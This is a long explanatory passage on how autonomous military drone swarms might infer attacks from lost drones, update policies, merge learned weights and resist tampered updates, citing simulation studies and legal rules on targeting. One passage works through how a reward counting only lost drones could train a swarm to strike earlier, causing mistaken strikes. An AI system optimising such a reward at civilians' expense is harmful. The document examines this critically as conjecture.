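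Harmless losses can be missing from the records too. A drone may fly out of range, finish its task and land at another base, where nobody connects its return with the earlier silence. Suppose that on flights without an attack, 150 of every 1,000 drones fall silent, but the records list only 100 of them as harmless. The swarm then learns that the probability of silence without an attack is 0.10, when the true value is 0.15. With the true value, the likelihood ratio is 4 and one silent drone puts the chance of attack at 17%, compared with 24% using the incomplete records. If the threshold for a response is 20%, the missing records change the decision.

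If the software labels every drone that doesn't return as a victim of attack, it will overestimate enemy activity, because some drones break down or crash. If it learns only from drones that return, its data will include no fatal attacks. Waiting helps in some cases, because a drone that reappears after an hour provides the missing label, but a swarm that updates itself during the mission may already have learned from a wrong label. If the other drones then avoid the area, they will collect no evidence that it was safe.

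An experiment on a related problem shows that a detector can score well and still fail on cases missing from its training data. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) tested software that listens for radio signals and decides whether a controller is linked to a drone. When the researchers trained it without examples of a controller that was switched on but had no drone, it distinguished linked drones from background signals with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.992. But it also reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans that contained only a controller.

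Adding the missing examples to the training data, along with a limit on false confirmations, reduced the false confirmation rate from 0.350 to 0.050 across the drones. But the share of real links that the software detected fell from 0.900 to 0.400, and it postponed a decision on 42.1% of scans. The researchers tested three commercial drones indoors, at distances of about 1.5 to 2.5 metres, so the rates are weak evidence of how the software would perform on a battlefield. They could record the missing case by switching on a controller, but a swarm cannot easily create a reliable set of examples of its own destruction.

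### From danger to a target

A system that reacts to lost communication may treat three different conclusions as one: "this area is dangerous", "an enemy is present" and "this object is a lawful target". Each requires evidence that the previous one does not.

Silence can be evidence that an area is dangerous even when its cause is unknown, because drones disappear more often in dangerous places than in safe ones. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) proposes estimating a robot's chance of surviving each stretch of a route and revising the estimate whenever a robot survives or is destroyed. A planner can use these estimates to choose a safer route.

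Even this modest conclusion can take many losses. Srivastava, Kontoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Networks for Path-Based Sensors*, simulated robots crossing a grid of 225 cells with seven hidden hazards. The robots could not communicate, so the only information available at the base was whether each one returned. The estimated danger along a robot's path rose when the robot disappeared, because nobody knew which cell had destroyed it, and fell when the robot returned. The model assumed that 5% of robots would fail without encountering a hazard.

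The method sent robots one at a time. When each hazard had a 90% chance of destroying a robot that entered its cell, an average of about 25 robots were lost before uncertainty about the map fell to a tenth of its original level. With a 70% chance, about 60 were lost. An earlier method lost more than 1,000 in both cases. A swarm of eight drones would run out long before reaching that level of certainty. The simulated hazards also stayed in place, whereas an enemy unit can leave before the next drone arrives, so a battlefield map would go out of date before the swarm finished it.

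The second conclusion, that an enemy is present, requires the system to rule out other dangers that could make the same area risky, such as fire, bad weather or jamming by friendly forces. Silence may raise the chance that an enemy is there, as it did in the valley, but the size of the increase depends on how much better enemy action explains the silence than the alternatives do.

The third conclusion is that a particular object was responsible for the attack. Suppose three vehicles are parked in the valley and any attack must have come from exactly one of them, with nothing to indicate which. After one drone falls silent, the chance of an attack is 24%, so the chance that a given vehicle is responsible is 8%. The mistaken calculation from three silences raises this to about 31%. Even if an attack were certain, the chance would be only 33%. More silent drones cannot raise it further, because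 the silence would be just as likely whichever vehicle was responsible. Distinguishing between the vehicles requires other evidence, such as images or a measured source for the jamming signal.

Even if the swarm identifies the responsible vehicle, attacking it may still be unlawful. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The attacker must also consider the expected harm to civilians. The swarm cannot tell from a lost radio link who is standing beside the vehicle or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

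The decision threshold cannot close this gap, because a 90% chance that the swarm was attacked does not mean a 90% chance that a particular vehicle is a lawful target. Software can hide the difference if it stores a single "threat score" for each location and uses it both to plan routes and to rank targets. If a drone then lost contact behind a hill, the software would raise the score of its last known position, and a tractor parked there could move up the target list.

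## How losses change a unit's behaviour

A threat score that rises after each lost drone can change what the remaining drones do next. The effect can outlast the mission if the software uses the loss to update the policy or an estimate stored for later flights. Most published designs for swarms that suffer losses instead use a policy that finished training before the flight and still works with fewer drones.

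### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy by trial and error, repeats a short cycle. The drone makes an observation, such as a reading of radio interference, and the policy uses it to choose an action, such as entering an area. The software then receives a reward, a number that scores what happened, and uses it to update a stored value that the next action depends on.

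The simplest version stores one number for each area, the estimated chance *D* that a drone entering it will not come back. After each visit the software applies this rule:

new *D* = old *D* + α × (*x* − old *D*)

Here *x* is the outcome of the visit, 1 for a loss and 0 for a safe return. The difference in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the update corrects. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 it equals the outcome of the last visit.

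In an invented example, *D* starts at 0.05 and α is 0.3, so the estimate moves 30% of the way towards each outcome. One loss raises it to 0.335, a second to 0.53 and a third to 0.67. Each safe return multiplies it by 0.7. The example assumes that every lost drone is correctly identified, although in practice the swarm would have to infer losses from drones going silent.

Training a policy follows the same pattern, with one more term for each weight:

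change in weight = step size × (reward received − reward expected) × direction

The direction is positive if raising the weight makes the chosen action more likely and negative if it makes the action less likely. In the earlier toy policy, a single weight of 0.40 lets a drone fly on at an interference reading of 0.8. This time the drone never returns. If the reward is −1, the expected reward was 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the direction is −1, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−1.5) × (−1), or +0.15. The weight becomes 0.55, and the next drone with the same reading turns back.

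The estimate *D* affects one area, but the new weight affects every area where a drone measures similar interference, even if no drone has been lost there.

### Avoidance that confirms itself

Suppose the swarm avoids any area whose estimated danger is above 0.5. After two losses the estimate is 0.53, and the drones stop visiting. The swarm then learns nothing new about the area, so the estimate stays at 0.53 however safe the area is. If the drones had kept visiting and returned safely, five passes would have lowered the estimate to 0.37, 0.26, 0.18, 0.13 and then 0.09.

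A swarm that instead underestimates the danger tends to correct its error, because it keeps visiting and its losses push the estimate up. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on even a cold one. Their paper, which is about people and organisations, shows that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

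Bad luck alone can cause this. If an area really destroys 5% of visiting drones, the chance of losing two in a row is only 0.25%. But with α at 0.3, two consecutive losses push the estimate above 0.5 even if it started at zero. A swarm that visited 40 such areas ten times each would, on average, abandon about one of them by chance, and under this rule it would never go back.

Slower learning helps, but Denrell and March also identified a drawback, which is that the learner stays longer with options that really are bad. If α were 0.1, the estimate would pass 0.5 only after seven losses in a row. A swarm of eight drones that met a deadly air defence would have one left when it began to avoid it.

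The bias remains even if the swarm keeps visiting but does so less often. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved this for learners that respond to a poor estimate by sampling the option less. He also found that most learners who follow Bayes' rule underestimate an option's expected value. The swarm's problem therefore comes partly from how it gathers evidence, so a better formula for *D* would not fully solve it.

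One remedy is to test the suspect area by sending drones into it. Five test flights would lose an average of 0.25 drones if the true chance of loss is 5%, and 4.5 drones if it is 90%, but the swarm doesn't know the true chance in advance. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies how to rank paths when a robot may fail before it can make any further observations. Srivastava and colleagues, working on robots whose failure to return is the only evidence of hazards, chose each path to gain as much information about the hazards as possible. Uncertainty about whether a hazard is present is greatest when its probability is 50%, so a planner of this kind may send robots towards an area just when a cautious swarm would abandon it.

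The direction of the response can be unclear even within one design. For their simulated team that maps hazards, Srivastava and colleagues proposed a risk setting that changes with the share of robots lost:

setting = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (robots lost / total robots)

Values below 1 make the planner cautious and values above 1 make it bold. With an invented range of 0.5 to 1.5, a team of eight would start at 0.5, reach 1.0 after four losses and 1.25 after six. The formula therefore makes the planner bolder as losses increase, although the paper introduces the method as favouring safer paths as failures accumulate. The paper's stated reason is that some extra exploration after early losses can locate the danger and prevent further losses. That may be sensible for cheap robots mapping a cave, but a commander told only that the swarm "adapts to losses" would probably expect it to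 become more cautious.

### Policies that tolerate losses without learning from them

A policy can handle losses well without learning from them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from ground sensors. Each mission had up to eight drones and 36 sensors, and succeeded if the team visited every sensor within 500 seconds. When a drone failed, the software removed it from the other drones' observations, and they acted as a smaller team would, with no change to their policy's weights.

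The researchers trained one policy without failures and two with different failure rates, then tested all three at each rate. At the highest rate, each drone had a 0.2% chance of failing at every step, or about 18% over 100 steps. Success rates were between 98.9% and 99.7% in every test, and training with failures did not consistently improve them. Training with different team sizes mattered more. When the researchers raised the failure rate much further, a policy trained only on teams of five did much worse, while the one trained on teams of different sizes kept a high success rate.

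These numbers come from an easy kind of loss. The surviving drones learned of each failure immediately through reliable communication, and drones failed at random, so a loss did not indicate where the danger was. Lamenza and colleagues also trained only once for each condition, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

Other simulations concern the swarm's communication network. When many drones disappear at once, the survivors may split into groups that cannot reach one another. *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network that works on a graph, a set of points joined by links. The method links surviving drones to destroyed ones nearby and calculates a position for each survivor that would reconnect the swarm. In simulation this shortened recovery by 75.4%. The method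 assumes that a satellite detects which drones are missing and broadcasts the positions of the whole swarm, so it depends on outside communication at a time when an enemy is likely to be attacking that communication.

It is less clear whether this network's weights stay fixed in use. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a 2024 method from the same group as "online iteration", which suggests that the software refines its answer again for each new pattern of damage. If the 2025 method does the same, some weights may change after deployment. Even then, the software would be solving a single geometry problem, not learning from experience which places or actions are dangerous.

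The 2026 method uses a fixed policy. Lin and colleagues trained it on swarms of 20 drones and ran it on swarms of up to 500 without retraining. Average recovery time was 24.1% shorter than with the best competing method. Each drone uses information from its own surviving group, the last known positions of nearby failed drones and a reference point agreed before the damage. All the destruction happens before recovery begins, so the method is not tested against a threat that is still active. The 2025 paper describes survivors filling the gaps left by destroyed drones. If whatever destroyed those drones is still there, restoring the network could send the survivors into its range.

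A swarm can also replan after each loss without a trained policy. *United We Stand* (2024) presents a planning algorithm in which drones coordinate through regret matching. Each drone calculates how much better each alternative would have done so far than its own choices, then chooses among the alternatives in proportion to that regret. If two plans have regrets of 3 and 1, the drone chooses them with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The regrets change during the mission, but the drones use them for the current plan and not as a lasting policy. The algorithm did substantially better than earlier ones when simulated drones failed often.

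The best-known recent example is HG-STR, a method tested in simulated strikes and developed mainly at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China. *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it represents drones, targets and search areas as different kinds of points in a graph, and gives each drone a memory to fill gaps in what it can observe. In simulation, HG-STR raised the task completion rate by 37.14% compared with rule-based methods, and kept a 94% success rate when drones could communicate only over very short distances.

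IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reported a more dramatic figure, a "100 per cent kill rate", for ten drones that found and destroyed every target in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. The paper's abstract doesn't contain that claim, and DonanımHaber's *Çin’den savaş alanını değiştirebilecek algoritma* said it applied only to some scenarios, so the two percentages may describe different tests. DroneXL's *china drone swarm hunts through jamming* (2026) urged heavy scepticism and pointed out that a perfect score in a simulator partly reflects how the simulator was built.

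HG-STR appears to be a fixed policy with memory. DonanımHaber reported that the team trained it in a small scenario and reused it in larger ones without retraining, and that flight tests were still to come. A drone that loses contact keeps working from the last known positions of its teammates and targets, so it risks acting on old information. After one minute, a vehicle driving at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within 600 metres of its remembered position, which may be good enough for resuming a search but is much weaker grounds for a strike.

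### Designs that learn during the mission

Proposals for learning in flight have far less evidence behind them. In 2021, Cybenko and Hallman proposed letting some units act suboptimally. This would counter self-confirming avoidance, because the units that take risks would collect evidence that a cautious swarm never would. They illustrated the trade-offs with simulations based on epidemic models, which can show how quickly a change might spread through a group but not whether a drone would learn the right thing from a real loss.

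Bychkov (2026), in *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, offers a more detailed design. It has three levels. The top level selects a strategy for the whole swarm every 1 to 10 seconds, the middle level coordinates groups, and the bottom level adjusts each drone's own controller every 10 to 50 milliseconds. The bottom level uses Hebbian plasticity, a rule inspired by the brain in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. In slightly simplified notation, the weight of a connection changes by:

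Δ*w* = η × *M* × [*x* × *y* + *k* × *y* × (*r* − *r̄*)]

Here *x* and *y* are the activity at the two ends of the connection, η is the learning rate, and *M* is a signal from the middle level that turns learning up or down. The last bracket compares the latest reward *r* with the recent average *r̄*, and *k* sets the weight of that comparison.

Suppose η is 0.1, *M* and *k* are both 1, *x* is 0.8 and *y* is 0.5. With an average reward, the weight rises by 0.04. If the reward is 0.5 below average, the weight still rises, by 0.015. It falls only when the reward is more than 0.8 below average. With these settings, a drone can strengthen a habit simply by repeating it, even if the results are somewhat poor.

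In this design, when groups lose contact with one another, the top level stops and each group continues with the last strategy. When coordination inside a group fails, each drone uses its trained policy with frozen weights. An isolated drone falls back on simple behaviour, but its bottom level continues to learn. The levels that coordinate the swarm therefore stop learning before the level that acts alone. Because *M* normally comes from the middle level, an isolated drone needs a default value of *M*.

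Identical drones will gradually become different if they have different experiences. Bychkov presents this as an advantage, because the swarm would acquire specialists for different terrain. To keep the process safe, he freezes the connections responsible for avoiding collisions, staying inside permitted boundaries and returning to base. He also limits how much the weights can change in one update, but this does not by itself limit the total change. If a weight could change by 0.001 per update and the drone made 50 updates a second, the weight could move by 0.15 in three seconds, enough to reverse the toy policy's decision.

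The architecture is still theoretical and is meant for rescue drones. Bychkov plans to validate it in simulation within the next two years, then fly it on 10 to 30 drones. His guarantees also depend on conditions not yet tested in simulation or flight, including that changes in the weights are small enough.

### Too few losses, and too many explanations

A swarm has little experience to learn from during a battle. The policy in Lamenza and colleagues' simulation needed 5.3 million training steps to reach a 90% success rate in three consecutive checks. At one step per second, that is about 61 days of continuous flight. A swarm that learns during an hour's mission can only make small adjustments to a policy it already has.

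Losses are even rarer than ordinary steps, and each one is ambiguous. Two losses in two visits would happen 25% of the time if each visit had a 50% chance of loss, and 9% of the time if the chance were 30%. Two visits are too few to tell these cases apart with any confidence. Waiting for more evidence means losing more drones, so the swarm has to act on estimates that would look far too weak in a laboratory.

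Even when the software knows a drone was lost, it can't tell from the loss alone which mistake caused it. Suppose a drone crossed a ridge, sent a radio message a minute later and vanished ten seconds after that. The enemy may have seen it on the ridge or located its signal, or its motor may have failed. Working out which action to blame is called credit assignment. Many learning methods give more weight to recent actions by applying a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per second, the message would receive about 90% of the full blame and the crossing about 49%. The software would learn mainly to avoid transmitting, even if crossing the ridge caused the loss.

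The opposite problem arises when a lost drone did something useful. A scout might send a warning that saves the other seven and then be lost itself. Unless the learning method credits the warning with what the team achieved afterwards, it will count the warning as part of a failure. Lamenza and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, MA-POCA, that addresses this by assigning credit to agents after they are gone. They saw no evidence that the problem mattered in their own simulation, where losses were random and no drone could save another by giving a warning. It may matter more in combat, because useful actions such as scouting ahead are often dangerous.

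Learning from new events can also damage behaviour that a policy learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights support many behaviours. In the toy policy, raising the weight from 0.40 to 0.55 makes a drone turn back from a jammer. But the drone now also turns back from a friendly relay station that produces the same reading of 0.8, although the policy worked there before the update. Larger networks have more capacity to distinguish the two cases, but training on only the newest events can still overwrite what they learned earlier.

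Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each update, by freezing some of the weights, as Bychkov proposes, or by training a separate correction, as on the civil quadrotor that carried a payload. None of these measures identifies which old skills a swarm will need next. Even without forgetting, a swarm may have had too little practice at some team sizes. When Lamenza and colleagues gave small teams a larger share of the training missions, the success rate of a drone working alone rose by 9.7 percentage points. A swarm that learned in the field would gain most of its early experience as a full team, but might need to work as a small one after heavy losses.

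### Rewards that leave something out

A learning system is trained to maximise its reward, so it can learn to neglect anything important that the reward leaves out. In the data-collection simulation, the team earned 10 points for each sensor and received a small penalty for each step that collected nothing. There was no penalty for losing a drone, so a loss mattered only because fewer drones usually took longer to finish. This omission is harmless in a study where no policy can change the failure rate. In combat, the same reward could train drones to fly through a dangerous area whenever the route saved enough time.

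Whoever sets the penalty for losing a drone decides how many drones a search is worth, perhaps without describing the decision in those terms. Suppose the swarm earns 10 points for a completed search and loses 10 for each lost drone. Entering an area then has a positive expected score if its danger is below 0.5, the limit in the earlier example. If the penalty rises to 90 points, the limit drops to 0.1, and the swarm stops entering an area after a single loss. At 190 points, the swarm would gain nothing on average by leaving base, even at the starting danger estimate of 0.05.

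Timing can also distort a reward. In the system Lin and colleagues describe, drones receive a success signal only when separated groups reconnect, while a penalty accumulates with each step. With invented values of 10 points for success and −0.1 per step, reconnecting after 30 steps would score 7, but reconnecting after 200 would score −10. A failed attempt that ended after 30 steps would score −3, so the software would rate a difficult success below a quick failure. Their remedy is to reward drones for acting like successful examples and to compare their time with an expert method's time on the same problem. A swarm facing an unfamiliar threat in the field would have no such expert record.

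### From learning to conduct

Rerouting is the change in behaviour with the strongest evidence. Planners in several simulations change paths after robots disappear, and drones in the American flight test steered around a transmitter, though neither result required changing a policy's weights. A swarm that learned from its own losses to reroute would probably behave much the same at first, but it might also avoid distant places that resembled the site of a loss.

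A policy penalised for group losses might learn to spread drones out, because dispersed drones are harder to destroy together. In the network simulations, however, survivors move to restore their links. Whether a swarm dispersed or reconnected would depend on the reward. If the software counted drones that had moved out of radio range as further losses, it could push the survivors even farther apart.

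Drones might learn to stop transmitting after losses, but this remains conjecture. A learning method that attributes losses to recent actions could associate transmitting with destruction. HG-STR learned before use which information to select from its teammates, but Zhang and colleagues did not report drones that stopped transmitting after losses. If drones did go silent, each would appear to its neighbours to have been destroyed, and the operator would lose track of the swarm even without jamming.

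The most serious change would be a lower threshold for using force, though none of the studies described here demonstrates it. A reward that counts only lost drones could produce this change. Suppose that, over 100 encounters, a swarm loses two drones if it waits to confirm targets and one if it attacks early, but attacking early also causes ten mistaken strikes. If each lost drone subtracts one point, attacking early scores −1 and waiting scores −2. Subtracting a point for each mistaken strike as well would lower the score for attacking early to −11, but only if the software detects all the mistakes, which are harder to record than the loss of a drone. If it detected only one in 20, attacking early would score −1.5 on average, again better than waiting.

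## How changes spread through the swarm

If one drone learns to turn back from interference, or to attack sooner, the new behaviour can spread to the rest of the swarm in two ways. The drones may share model updates, so that one drone's training changes the weights of all the others. They may also react to their neighbours' actions, which changes the swarm's behaviour even if they share no updates. Engineers can choose not to build a channel for sharing updates, but reactions between neighbours are harder to remove because coordination depends on them.

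Companies describe military uses of shared learning for recognition rather than tactics. Defence Blog reported that Scaleout and AI Verse were aiming to develop models for spotting drones and for surveillance. Learned tactics have therefore spread through shared weights only in theory and simulation so far.

### Averaging what several nodes have learned

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for mobile phones. A server sends the current weights to a group of nodes and averages the new weights that they return after training, giving more influence to nodes with more data:

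new *w* = (*n*₁ × *w*₁ + *n*₂ × *w*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …)

Here *w*₁ is the value that node 1 returns for a given weight, and *n*₁ is the number of samples it trained on. The server repeats the calculation for every weight in the network.

In an invented example, three nodes train on 100, 100 and 800 samples and return the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average, weighted by sample count, is (50 + 50 + 720) / 1,000, or 0.82. All three nodes then use 0.82, although the data at two of them supported 0.5. The third node's data can therefore change how the other drones act. In the toy policy, with its limit of 0.40, a drone with the weight 0.5 flies on at an interference reading of 0.6 (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), while a drone with the weight 0.82 turns back (0.82 × 0.6 = 0.49).

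A sample count doesn't measure how varied a node's data is. The 800 samples could all come from one drone circling one jammer for a few minutes, and the 100 from 100 separate flights. *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments* (Mahmood, Shakeel and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for part of its merging, which gives a node more influence over a weight if that node's predictions are sensitive to it. If the sensitivities in the example were 4, 4 and 1, the merged value would be 0.54, and the drone would fly on. The choice of merging formula can therefore reverse a decision based on the same evidence. Mahmood and colleagues prove that their rule minimises one measure of disagreement between the models, but point out that this doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

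Averaging can also dilute what a node has learned about its own surroundings. Mahmood and colleagues simulated 40 drones that sorted objects into five classes while flying over a city, a village, a forest and a lake. Twelve of the drones changed zones during the mission. Their method keeps a common core network but trains a separate output stage for each zone, and software on the drone selects the stage that best fits the drone's current observations. After a move from forest to city, this method ended at about 97% accuracy, compared with 82% for plain federated averaging. In the forest, it misclassified 17 people as vegetation, compared with 36 for an earlier method that merges updates in groups. The simulation used artificial data instead of images, and the designers knew the zone boundaries in advance, so real drones would probably do worse.

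With this design, a version number for the shared weights also wouldn't fully identify the model any one drone was running. Each drone has some parameters that it does not share. They rescale signals inside the network, and the drone adjusts them in flight when its predictions become uncertain. After a merge, the 40 drones have the same core weights but can still be running 40 slightly different models.

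### A split swarm that reconnects

Suppose a ridge cuts the eight drones in the valley into two groups of four. Both groups start from the approved model and keep learning separately. When they reconnect, there are at least three versions (the approved model and one from each group), and merging creates a fourth. If every drone had learned alone, there would be ten, counting the approved and merged models. Nobody has tested the merged model, because it did not exist until the software calculated it.

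Averaging two networks that each work well can produce one that works badly. If a mast stands in the drones' path, one group may learn to steer 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right. Both avoid the mast, but the average of the two angles is zero, which steers a drone straight into it. Merging real networks means averaging thousands or millions of weights rather than one steering angle, so the result is harder to predict.

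McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging neural networks could in general produce "an arbitrarily bad model". They tested this with pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a separate set of 600 examples. The average was much worse than either network when the two started from different random weights, but better than both when they started from the same weights. When a swarm splits, both groups begin with the same model, so they have this advantage.

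The advantage shrinks the longer the groups train apart. In a preliminary experiment with ten nodes, *Model Merging* (2026) found that its alternative to plain averaging helped more when the nodes trained for longer between merges, which fits the view that plain averaging works less well as nodes drift apart. *Local Superior Soups* (2024) tested five nodes with a single merge and found that accuracy fell once each node took more than eight training steps. *FedShard* (2025) trained 32 nodes in separate groups and merged the groups in stages. Accuracy dropped sharply after each merge and recovered poorly in the next stage until the researchers changed the merging rule. With that rule and a better division of training rounds, the model reached 64.14% accuracy, more than standard federated averaging. All of these experiments used image classification and none used drones, so the figures show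 the direction of the problem but not its size in a swarm.

Even rare contact may make a large difference. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, trained 16 nodes on different mixes of images. In each round, a node had a 20% chance of exchanging weights with one random partner. The individual models performed about as poorly as models trained with no contact, but averaging their weights produced a far better model. Without any contact, the averaged model's accuracy stayed close to zero. Most of the experiments started from different random weights, which makes merging harder than in a swarm that starts from one approved model, so a complete split might do less damage to such a swarm. The individual models gave little sign of whether the merge would work, so a technician who tested returning drones one at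 a time could miss the difference.

Software can refuse to merge some updates. In the design by Mahmood and colleagues, the central server accepts only updates that started from the latest shared version. If the rest of the swarm has merged its models while a drone was out of contact, the server rejects the update that drone built on the older version. This avoids mixing incompatible updates, but it discards what the drone learned where the link failed, which may be the experience most useful to the swarm.

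*Sovereign Edge AI Software*, Scaleout's sales brochure, claims instead that a drone that loses its signal continues to learn and that its updates "merge automatically" when it reconnects. This is hard to reconcile with Hellander's remark to TechRadar that small platforms typically run their models in flight without retraining them. If the product works as described and no person approves the merge, the swarm could start using an untested model as soon as the link returns.

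Robots can share information without sharing model weights. In a laboratory test for *IR2* (2024), three wheeled robots explored a 25-by-10-metre area, repeatedly lost contact and combined their maps when they met again. All three ran the same trained policy throughout. A mistake on a shared map can still send a robot the wrong way, but an operator can delete the mistake without changing the policy that testers approved.

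### Corrupted updates

A shared update can be wrong because somebody has tampered with it. Researchers call a node Byzantine if it may send arbitrary or malicious values, either because it is faulty or because an enemy controls it. *EdgeAgentX* (2025), a proposed framework for military communication networks, combines federated learning with defences against adversarial attack.

Plain averaging offers little protection. Suppose five nodes with equal amounts of data return 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 9.0. The average is 2.21, far from anything the four honest nodes learned. Robust aggregation instead uses a calculation that extreme values affect less. The median, or middle value, is 0.52. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, also gives 0.52. Another rule, Krum, selects an update close to many of the others.

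These rules work only if enough honest nodes take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a low share of corrupted nodes across the whole network can be misleading when connections come and go. For example, two corrupted drones in a swarm of eight make up only 25%, so the honest majority would normally determine the median. But if only three drones chosen at random can connect in a given round, there is an 11% chance that both corrupted ones are among them and form a majority. Over ten such rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 68%. The paper notes that an unsafe round doesn't always ruin the model, but jamming can weaken the defence while making learning more urgent.

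Robust rules can also discard accurate information. In the earlier example, the median of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.5. If only the third node had met a new jammer, the rule would ignore what that node had learned. It cannot distinguish a rare but real experience from a false one, because both look like outliers. A looser rule lets the swarm adapt faster but gives it less protection against tampering, so the designer's setting will depend on which matters more.

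These rules also don't catch a mistake that all the nodes share. If every drone labels each silence as an enemy attack, their updates will agree, and the median will pass the error on. Joshi and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of units so that one weakness doesn't affect them all. But federated averaging needs networks with matching weights, so a swarm with very different models would have to share its learning in some other way. An opponent could also mislead uncompromised drones without tampering with any update, since the drones learn from what the opponent does.

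### How silence can spread

A change can spread without any exchange of weights if drones respond to each other's behaviour. Suppose each drone has learned from earlier losses to stop transmitting when it detects signs of an attack. When one drone stops transmitting as a precaution, its neighbours classify it as lost, and some of them stop transmitting too.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Each silent drone has four neighbours that are still transmitting, and each neighbour falls silent with probability 0.2. The first silence leads on average to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 more, those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The total is:

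1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

So a single silence, perhaps from a flat battery, leaves about five drones silent on average. If each neighbour's probability of reacting is 0.3, each silence leads to an average of 1.2 more, the sum grows without limit, and the cascade can run through the whole swarm. But there is a 24% chance that none of the first four neighbours reacts, and overall about a 60% chance that the cascade dies out by itself.

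The change between these two outcomes is abrupt. The average total is 5 at a probability of 0.20, 25 at 0.24, and unlimited from 0.25 upwards. A small weight update could therefore make each drone only slightly more cautious but the swarm far more likely to fall silent. An observer watching a single drone would probably not notice the difference. The behaviour is emergent because it also depends on how many neighbours each drone has.

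The model, a branching process, assumes that the swarm is very large, that every drone reacts independently with the same probability, and that no drone starts transmitting again. It also assumes that each silent drone has four transmitting neighbours, which exaggerates the spread. After the first drone, one of the four is the drone whose silence set off the reaction, so only three are left to react. With this correction, the average total falls to 3 at a probability of 0.2 and 13 at 0.3, and an unlimited cascade becomes possible only above one third. Shared neighbours reduce the total further, and in a swarm of eight it can't exceed eight.

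The model also makes the overly optimistic simplification that a drone is equally likely to react to each silence. A drone that has already lost contact with two neighbours may be much more likely to react when a third goes silent. Software that treats the silences as independent evidence would calculate a sharply rising probability of an attack, even though each silence after the first was only a response to an earlier one. If the software then recorded every silence as a loss and trained on those records, the drones would react even more readily next time.

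No cascade of this kind was reported in the trials described earlier, so its likelihood in a real swarm is unknown. A designer could reduce the risk by having drones announce a planned silence or check in briefly at times their neighbours know. Both remedies require some transmission, which the cautious drone was trying to avoid.

### Several learners at once

If only one drone in a swarm is learning, it can treat the others as part of a fairly stable environment. When its neighbours learn too, their responses change, so the same action can have a different result from one minute to the next. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Old recordings become less useful because they show how well an action worked beside neighbours that have since changed.

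The difficulty can arise even if every drone makes a sensible correction. Suppose the drones share a radio channel that works best at 100 messages a second, and the current total is 110. Each drone that learns changes its own rate by half of the error it observes, or 5 messages in this case. The effect depends on how many drones learn at the same time:

| Drones learning | Total after one update | Total after two updates |
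|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 102.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 110 |
| 8 | 70 | 190 |

One learning drone reduces the error steadily, and two remove it immediately. With four, the total keeps swinging between 90 and 110. With eight, the drones' combined correction is four times the error, so the channel goes from slightly too busy to underused and then badly overloaded. In a test with one learning drone and seven fixed ones, the rule would have appeared to work well.

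This calculation is invented, and the experiments on merging don't measure the same effect. They used photographs, which stay the same whatever the nodes learn, so the nodes' models could differ but couldn't change one another's data. A swarm would have both problems, because drones would train on different experiences and each merge would change how they behave, and therefore what they experience next.

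Smaller corrections help, because eight drones that each corrected one sixteenth of the error would together correct half of it. But the right size depends on how many drones are learning, and that number is unknown when the swarm has lost links. A correction size that is safe for eight drones would be slow for two survivors, which would together correct only an eighth of the error in each step. Drones could also take turns learning, but they would need to communicate to agree on an order.

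In Bychkov's proposed rescue swarm, the levels learn at different speeds, which may reduce conflict between the swarm's overall strategy and the control of a single drone. This would do less to reduce conflict between neighbours, since all the drones on the bottom level would still be changing their controllers at the same fast pace. A more cautious approach is to train the drones together before the mission and then freeze the policy, as Lamenza and colleagues did in their simulation. The drones are then predictable to one another but can't learn anything new.

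### Two swarms that adapt to each other

An opposing swarm would also learn, but with the aim of making the first swarm fail. Published work on such encounters is mostly theory and simulation, and much of it uses fixed rules. For example, Walton and colleagues optimise the paths of defenders against an attacking swarm, but neither side learns from the engagement.

Even fixed rules can produce very different outcomes. In a review of earlier research, Walton and colleagues describe work by Kolon and Schwartz on colliding swarms. Depending on communication delay, interaction strength and angle of approach, the two swarms may fly on together, circle each other or scatter. Hindes and colleagues later calculated a critical strength of interaction between the swarms that separates scattering from circling. If learning changed how strongly drones reacted to the other swarm, it could move an encounter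 across such a boundary. This is conjecture, because the calculations assume that the rules don't change.

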